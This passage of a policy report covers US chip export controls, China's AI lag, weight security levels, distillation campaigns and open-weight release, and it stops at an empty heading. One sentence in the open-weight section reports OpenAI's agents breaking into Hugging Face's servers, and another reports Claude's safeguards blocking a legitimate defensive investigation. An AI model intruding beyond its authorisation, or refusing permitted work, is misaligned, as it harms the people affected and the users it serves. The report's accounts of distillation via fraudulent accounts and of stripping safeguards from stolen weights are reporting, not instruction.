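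Washington restricts every stage of AI production before the model itself. A ban on finished chips hurts Chinese developers quickly because they need more chips every year. A ban on chipmaking tools takes longer to hurt because factories can keep using the machines they have, but it is harder to get around, since China would have to replace specialised suppliers in several countries. Neither ban stops a company in Beijing from renting chips in Malaysia, so Washington has also begun to restrict remote access to them.

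These rules no longer cover the model itself. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the control on model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced in January 2025, as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but that had not been enforced.

American export rules reach foreign factories because most advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage of production. Foreign goods normally fall under these rules if at least 25 percent of their content is American, or 10 percent for goods going to sanctioned countries. In December 2024, Washington abolished that minimum for some chipmaking tools, so one American component can be enough (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, 2024). Other rules cover certain goods that foreign companies make with American software or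 equipment, even if the goods have no American content.

### The rules since October 2022

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China; limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips and tools, mostly in force from November 17 |
| December 2, 2024 | Limits on more tools and on high-bandwidth memory; over 140 new entries on the Entity List |
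| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China |
| May 31, 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| November 19, 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Through much of the history of chip controls, companies have found gaps in the rules and officials have then closed them. Nvidia's H800, on which DeepSeek trained, fell just within the 2022 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security then tightened the limits on chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and on chipmaking tools in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). By December 2024 the stated aim had grown to include limiting China's ability to make advanced chips itself.

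Chinese developers could legally buy H800s for about a year, and they could rent much better chips abroad for four years. Any estimate of the controls' effect therefore reflects restrictions with large gaps.

### The H200 trade

In January 2026 Washington relaxed its rules on selling one class of chip to China, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Until then, officials had refused licences for these chips by default. The Federal Register (2026) lists the new conditions for approval. A company's sales of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Buyers must screen their own customers so that blacklisted organisations can't use the chips remotely.

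Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, partly because Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. Nvidia later earned $2.4 billion from licensed data centre products in China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That total covers the whole Hopper generation, and Nvidia didn't say how much came from the H200.

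Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion had included all of them, the price would have been $4,000 each, far below what an H200 sells for, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Ten thousand chips is far fewer than 880,000, but enough to matter to a single laboratory. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the size of China's largest known runs, in about two months.

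On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. Within a year, the legal trade had gone from nothing to a small volume and back to nothing, and each government had blocked it at some point.

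### Renting chips in third countries

Offshore data centres gave Chinese developers a much larger way around the chip controls. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had gained around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. He attributed much of that growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

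Before November 2026, American rules required licences for sending advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company, anywhere in the world, with a Chinese parent, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips without receiving any, so the licence requirement didn't apply. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how such companies rented capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere to get access to hardware they couldn't import.

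Commerce released a rule on November 16 to close this gap, and it took effect on publication three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 or H200 this is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of those chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

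At the same 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips would take more than two years to complete one of China's largest training runs. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time. Splitting a large run between sites that share their work doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Separate sites that share nothing could each stay under it.

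The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the start-up's use counts. The supplier must obtain information about who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide it, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chips that customers installed years ago can also come under the rule if a data centre starts using them for Chinese companies. Data centres already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Commerce will judge applications case by case and take public comments until January 19, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

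Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because the Commerce Department thinks companies there are more likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved organisations.

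One way around the rule is its exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. Data centres may provide any amount of computing power for these systems, as long as the chips do nothing else. But companies claim the exemption by filing a report, and inspectors would find it hard to check from outside what a cluster in Malaysia is computing.

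The rule also applies only when someone exports or transfers hardware outside the United States, so it does not cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

Some older rentals may already have been illegal. An existing control covers chips sent abroad "for" a company headquartered in China. According to Commerce, as quoted by Holland & Knight, this has always included chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. Commerce advised companies that had read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Yet in May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told bona fide data centre operators that its guidance didn't require them to stop using their chips "until further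 notice", so a careful operator could easily have thought that renting to Chinese customers was lawful.

The financial estimates suggest that offshore sales were much larger than direct ones. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Nvidia's direct sales to China were $2.4 billion in the autumn quarter, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate. The forecast presumably also includes some sales to non-Chinese users that the new paperwork would delay or deter. Still, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He would have little reason to say this if Tencent could easily avoid the restriction.

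### Megaspeed and enforcement

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company, shows how slowly officials can act on suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had been investigating the company for months when Nvidia's legal team contacted them. The case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until about a year later, on November 23, 2026, along with six other Southeast Asian companies.

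By then the case had become a political scandal. On October 29 the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for it. The Straits Times reports that Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The scandal explains much of the sudden interest in chip controls but provides little evidence of their effect, because nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Megaspeed supplied to Chinese users.

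The total number of smuggled chips is also hard to estimate. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China added a million or more AI chips that year, but most of them may have been H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market and that has only about 15 percent of an H100's processing power. If so, 140,000 smuggled H100s would have supplied nearly as much raw processing power as all the legal chips together.

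Governments and companies are trying to find out where the chips go. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Nvidia and others had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can locate its processors for American audits.

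### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing several of these controls into law. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill by December 4, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

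The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would make it permanent. The bill also has provisions against remote access. A House committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January. That version would mainly have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.

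The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to include location tracking or another way to monitor stocks. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. It would have American officials negotiate with allied governments first, then impose controls on foreign companies. Negotiators softened the bill's ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own, so companies would instead need American permission. The change weakens the bill considerably if officials grant permission freely, because these machines need regular maintenance to keep producing.

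These bills would make the controls harder for a president to trade away. They would also come late, because the models that define the current gap were trained under looser rules.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, then measures how much earlier an American model reached the same score as a Chinese one. By this method, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of about four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but developers elsewhere also publish weights, so the estimate isn't strictly a measure of China's lag.

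In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The 80,000 Hours figure of six and a half months falls within that range.

All of these numbers could be too low. Developers can prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, and a follower that does this will look closer to the frontier than it is. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference on hard tasks, as Kimi K3's results on the simulated corporate network showed. American laboratories keep some of their best models from the public for a while, and comparing release dates leaves out that delay. Chinese laboratories may do the same, but they have usually had more reason to publish quickly, because they win users with open models.

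### What the gap in compute would predict

A simple calculation shows why a half-year lead is surprising. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. A developer that is *g* months behind is then training with as much compute as the leaders used *g* months ago, and the leaders' compute has since grown by a factor of

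5^(*g*/12)

A four-month gap equals a factor of about 1.7 in compute, and a seven-month gap equals a factor of about 2.6. If compute were all that mattered, Chinese developers would be performing as though they had 40 to 60 percent of their American competitors' compute.

China seems to have much less computing capacity than the United States. In 2025, Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters found about 75 percent of the world's capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China, a factor of 5, equivalent to a one-year gap. Colin Kahl's figures of 70 and 10 percent imply a larger factor of 7, or 14.5 months, and 80,000 Hours estimates a factor of 16, or almost 21 months.

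But this calculation leaves out improvements in training methods, which help both countries. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given result falls to about a third each year. If that is right and the leaders also use five times as much compute each year, their effective compute grows 15-fold annually. A Chinese developer that learns the new methods at the same time as the Americans then catches up with last year's American model much sooner, because it needs less compute than the Americans did.

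| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Source | Gap if only compute improves | Gap if both sides share better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Epoch AI, 2025 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 | Kahl | 14.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 16 | 80,000 Hours | 21 months | 12 months |

With a factor of 5, shared progress can explain a seven-month gap without any smuggling or copying, but a factor of 16 leaves about five months unexplained. Supporters of chip controls can take some comfort from the table, because it shows that compute can still matter when the gap in months is small. Sevenfold more compute would still be worth more than eight months.

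The assumption that both sides share methods favors China, though. American laboratories have stopped publishing many of their best ideas, so Chinese developers may have to rediscover them or learn them late. That delay would lengthen the table's predicted gap and leave more to be explained by other causes.

### Where the missing months may have gone

Chinese developers may use compute more efficiently after years of having to save it. American developers use many of the same techniques, but a company with plenty of chips has less reason to spend engineers' time on saving compute. It is hard to tell how much of any Chinese advantage in efficiency came from Chinese research and how much from distillation.

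Chinese companies may also have more compute than the national shares suggest. Epoch sorts clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used mostly by ByteDance doesn't count as Chinese. Smuggled chips are likely to be missing from any count. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed to be exported to China.

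This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the models rather than anonymous officials, but it doesn't show where the chips were. UA.News reports that leading Chinese laboratories had found access to Blackwell-generation systems outside China, which may have been legal before November. The same patterns could come from smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia or rented ones in Johor. The difference matters because the November rule can stop only the rentals.

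National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. Each country's chips are divided among many companies, and most of those chips are used to answer users' questions or run other services. If American companies devote a smaller share of their chips to training because they have many more customers, the two countries' training runs could be closer in size than their chip totals.

Estimates for individual models don't support this. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25 times the compute used in the largest known Chinese training runs, a bigger factor than any of the national ratios, and American developers have probably trained larger models since. A factor of 25 corresponds to a gap of 24 months if only compute improves, or 14 months if both sides share better methods. So Chinese companies seem to spread their compute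 more thinly than American ones, and their models are better than the size of their training runs would suggest.

These estimates are uncertain because developers in both countries keep their training compute secret. A Chinese company that used forbidden chips would have an added reason to understate its compute. If the largest Chinese runs were four times the estimated size, the compute gap would fall from a factor of 25 to about 6, and much of the puzzle would disappear.

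### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls create the Chinese competitor they were meant to prevent. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. This concern helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling China an older generation of chips could slow its push for chip independence while the United States kept its lead in performance.

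Beijing's response to the H200 counts against that theory. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the shipments to develop its own industry, UA.News reports. If Beijing wants independence enough to turn down chips, offering more of them won't remove the motive. The offer may have come four years too late, but knowing that doesn't help much in deciding what to sell now.

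The controls have also limited China's chip production. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. The two figures for 2025 differ by about 100,000 chips, and Huawei doesn't publish its output. Even 600,000 chips in 2026 would be fewer than the nearly 880,000 American chips that Commerce had approved for China by May.

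Some of Huawei's early chips used processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. According to the think tank CSIS, Huawei obtained more than two million of these dies through intermediaries who ordered them under false pretences. A 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Past production figures therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make on their own, and Huawei can't count on getting more dies this way.

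Two shortages make it hard for China to replace those dies and build complete chips around them. The first is of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML has never been able to sell to China. SMIC therefore makes its best chips with an older kind of lithography and has to expose the same layer several times to print small enough features, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

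The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which a few companies in South Korea and the United States dominate. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Once a company's stockpile runs out, its output depends on how quickly Chinese memory makers can learn to produce high-bandwidth memory. A foundry could double its output of processors and still deliver no more AI chips without more memory to go with them.

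Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to train models on Chinese hardware. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. An image generator is much smaller than a frontier language model, and larger training runs have gone less well. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips but, after persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia's for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. If the study is right about the Blackwell patterns, leading Chinese laboratories were still training on American hardware a year later.

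The chip controls create demand for Chinese chips, but the tool controls keep Chinese factories from meeting most of it. This suggests that the two work much better together. A ban on finished chips alone would have given Huawei a captive market and access to the tools needed to supply it.

### What economists have found

Economic research gives some support to both sides. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. In fields where they separated, Chinese companies took out more patents, but their productivity and market value fell. This is what one would expect if the companies were reinventing things they used to buy. More patents could eventually lead to better products, but the study mostly covers years before the chip controls and includes many industries besides chips, so it can't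 show whether Huawei will catch up.

Controls are also costly to the country that imposes them. In a 2024 paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, economists found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in total stock market value after Washington restricted their Chinese customers. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and they didn't find new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the lost ones. If these losses reduced their research budgets, the American lead would weaken in the long run.

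Nvidia can currently sell more chips than it can make. Kress said demand was so strong that the November rule would not affect the company's overall revenue. Chips that don't go to China go to other buyers, often American laboratories. Toolmakers are more exposed to lost Chinese sales. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland, and it can't easily find other buyers for machines that make older kinds of chips.

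### What would have happened without controls

The size of the lead doesn't show what effect the controls have had, because the United States might have led without them. American companies had more money, more customers and an early start in large language models. The steadiness of the lead doesn't settle the matter either, because critics can say that four years of controls have failed to widen it, while supporters can say that China would have closed it by now without them.

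The method used for the table above gives a rough estimate of how much chip controls have added to the American lead. If the United States has seven times China's compute, as Kahl's figures imply, and both sides share better methods, the predicted gap is eight and a half months. If China would have had half as much compute as the United States without controls, the gap would have been about three months, so the controls would have added five or six months.

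That estimate may be too favourable to the controls, because Chinese companies also have less to spend. The best available totals for 2026 put Chinese AI investment at about a fifth of the American figure. If China had bought compute in that proportion, the predicted gap would have been a little over seven months, and the controls would have added only about one more. The true effect could lie between these two estimates or outside them. Companies spend less on data centres when they can't buy the chips to fill them, so the low Chinese total may be partly a result of the controls.

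Chinese executives think the restrictions matter. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company, but money never had been. Lau's remark about the November rule supports this. An executive might exaggerate to win sympathy or state support, but it would be strange to tell investors this if it weren't true.

The November rule will give researchers better evidence than they have had so far. From February 17, 2027, foreign data centres will need licences to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If Commerce refuses most of the licences and the Chinese lag grows over the following year, especially at laboratories that relied on offshore chips, then the old loophole was reducing the American lead by giving Chinese companies compute. If the lag stays at seven months, the remaining explanations for how Chinese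 laboratories keep up are efficiency, distillation, smuggling and Chinese chips. Beijing could confound this test at any time by releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

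## Whether secrecy can protect a lead

Chip controls slow Chinese laboratories less if they can get American models, or the methods behind them, without doing the research themselves. American laboratories try to prevent this by keeping their weights private and no longer publishing many of their best ideas. Yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones, so either a lot is leaking or Chinese laboratories can stay that close without leaks.

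A laboratory can lose a model's value when someone steals the weights or training methods, when a competitor trains on the model's answers, when employees leave, or when the laboratory itself gives the model away. These losses can matter for months or years, and some cost far more to prevent than others.

### Stolen weights

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who steals a frontier model can run and adapt it without doing any more research. They can also strip out its safeguards.

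For most purposes, stealing a model would save Chinese laboratories only the half-year or so they would have needed to match it, and they would then have to steal the next one too. Some of the harm could last longer. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the two companies have developed software that can break some encryption standards, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An intelligence service that stole this software could read years of old messages, and its victims could do nothing about it afterwards. American officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

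The usual scale for measuring protection comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attack that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
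| 3 | Criminal syndicates, or insiders with fewer resources but better access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than 100 level 4 operations each year. A laboratory at level 3 can therefore expect to keep out criminals, but not a foreign intelligence service making a routine effort. Even level 5 offers no guarantee, since by definition a laboratory at that level could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations.

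The laboratories' security seems to have improved much less than their models. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on level 5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level 3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that this claim came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm it. But the claim is consistent with an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had done better.

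The size of model weights helps protect them. If a data centre limited transfers to unapproved destinations to 10 megabits a second, copying the roughly 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take about 26 days, long enough for guards to notice. A transfer limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so even level 2 requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

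Higher security levels are much more burdensome. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that laboratories would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit employees' access, all of which could slow development. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model at level 5 could serve customers at all. If it could not, companies that depend on selling access could lose revenue.

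Much of this would need government help, such as classified warnings about threats. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort. The companies have also begun to recruit from American intelligence agencies (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These steps are sensible, but a determined state will probably still have a fair chance of stealing a frontier model for the next two years or so.

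### Training methods

A stolen training method is useful for longer, because the thief can apply it to every later model. Its value depends on how much compute it saves and how long it stays secret.

Better methods and larger training runs together raise effective compute about 15-fold a year, which gives a rough way to value a secret. If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor *f*, its worth in months of progress is

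12 × log *f* / log 15

Stealing a method that halves the compute needed gains the thief about three months. A method that cuts it to a tenth gains about ten months, and one that cuts it to a hundredth gains about 20. These estimates are for a thief who can use the method as well as its inventors, which requires similar chips, data and engineers.

It is harder to say how long a secret will last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but give no average. Much depends on whether outsiders can see the results. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a description of its own method. OpenAI's release had already revealed a large part of the secret by showing that the idea worked. A method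 for preparing training data leaves fewer traces in the product and could stay secret much longer.

Some secrets in cryptography have lasted longer. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same system four years later. IBM and American intelligence kept a method of attacking codes secret for about 15 years. But few people outside government studied codes at the time, while thousands now work on AI, so most AI secrets probably won't last as long.

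The best-documented case of AI know-how theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. He uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that planned to train large models.

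In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that the engineer knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the restitution at nearly $190,000.

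The case shows that one employee could take many files from a company with a good reputation for security. It is weaker evidence about China's progress, because prosecutors didn't need to prove that the files had helped anyone. The sentence seems unlikely to deter someone who expects to use what he steals to start a valuable company.

Many methods could be stolen by taking much less than he did. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The report lists 44 ways to steal know-how, and the 20 experts consulted for it were most worried about those that involve people, including employees who talk too much. Computer break-ins are also a risk. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system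 in 2023.

Basic protection is cheap, and much of it is good practice for any company. Level 3 of the report's scheme for protecting training methods adds stricter rules on devices, formal limits on who may see which project, and monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff. These measures would inconvenience researchers but let them work normally. Level 4 includes restrictions on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected methods, provides living quarters on site and stops anyone from working in more than one of the most secret areas. That last rule could greatly hinder research, because new ideas often come from combining several projects.

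The experts disagreed about whether the higher security levels are worth it. Those from intelligence mostly thought physical measures such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. Nobody can settle this without some idea of how long the information would stay secret anyway.

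### Copying through ordinary access

Even if a company keeps its weights and methods completely secret, competitors can copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations around the same time.

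Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then took up the complaint in an April memo, accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American AI capabilities. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

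On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The targets included Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

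This kind of copying has to be repeated with each generation of models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If American companies could stop the copying, the effect should therefore show in the next generation of Chinese models.

AI companies can't entirely stop rivals from training on their models' outputs while they sell access to the public. Anthropic already gives up revenue by refusing commercial access in China. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which also burdens honest students and researchers. A company could hide more of a model's reasoning or limit how much anyone may use the model, but this would make its product worse.

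### How much distillation explains

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes American officials' September advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. Anthropic says recent Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Neither estimates distillation's effect in months or benchmark points. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter chip controls, so its judgement of their abilities deserves some caution.

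Distillation appears to supply only a small part of the training data. If the average exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. A Chinese laboratory still has to do the expensive early training that gives a model its general knowledge.

But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal later, when developers teach a trained model to reason, write code or use tools. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek showed that training on about 800,000 examples, most produced with R1, made much smaller models far better at reasoning. So even 150,000 exchanges with a stronger model could be useful. This later stage has also become more important. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 percent in early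 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that distillation explains most of China's progress. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet its models are among China's best. It may have relied more on other companies' models, or made better use of fewer answers. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months also goes back to 2023, while the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. Chinese developers could have copied American models earlier without anyone noticing, but there is less evidence of that.

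ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would grow to 13 or 14 months if it couldn't closely follow American work. This implies that all forms of following, including reading papers and studying released products, save China six or seven months. Distillation is only one of these, so it probably saves less, perhaps a few months. That would still be a large part of the current American lead, so American laboratories have good reason to resist distillation.

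Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relays a CNBC report that tighter access to chips and efforts against distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it. Just Security argues that the government should act against distillation regardless, to keep extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That argument holds even if distillation explains only a small part of China's commercial progress.

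### Giving the model away

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer see what people do with the model or ban those who misuse it, and users can remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Anthropic, which could ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. Releasing weights helps rivals most while the model is close to the frontier, though people can misuse an old model for years.

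Keeping a model closed has no security drawback, but it gives up the benefits of release. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a July letter, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack.

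American companies also benefit from China's open releases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can study Chinese open-weight models and the methods DeepSeek has described in detail, while publishing little in return. If Beijing tightened its draft licensing rules enough to stop these releases, that alone might shrink the American lead a little.

Published research can stay useful for longer than any single model. Google researchers described the transformer in an open paper in 2017, and developers in the US and China still build on it. If Google had kept the idea secret, it might have gained a long lead, but it would have missed the improvements that thousands of outsiders made.

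### People who leave

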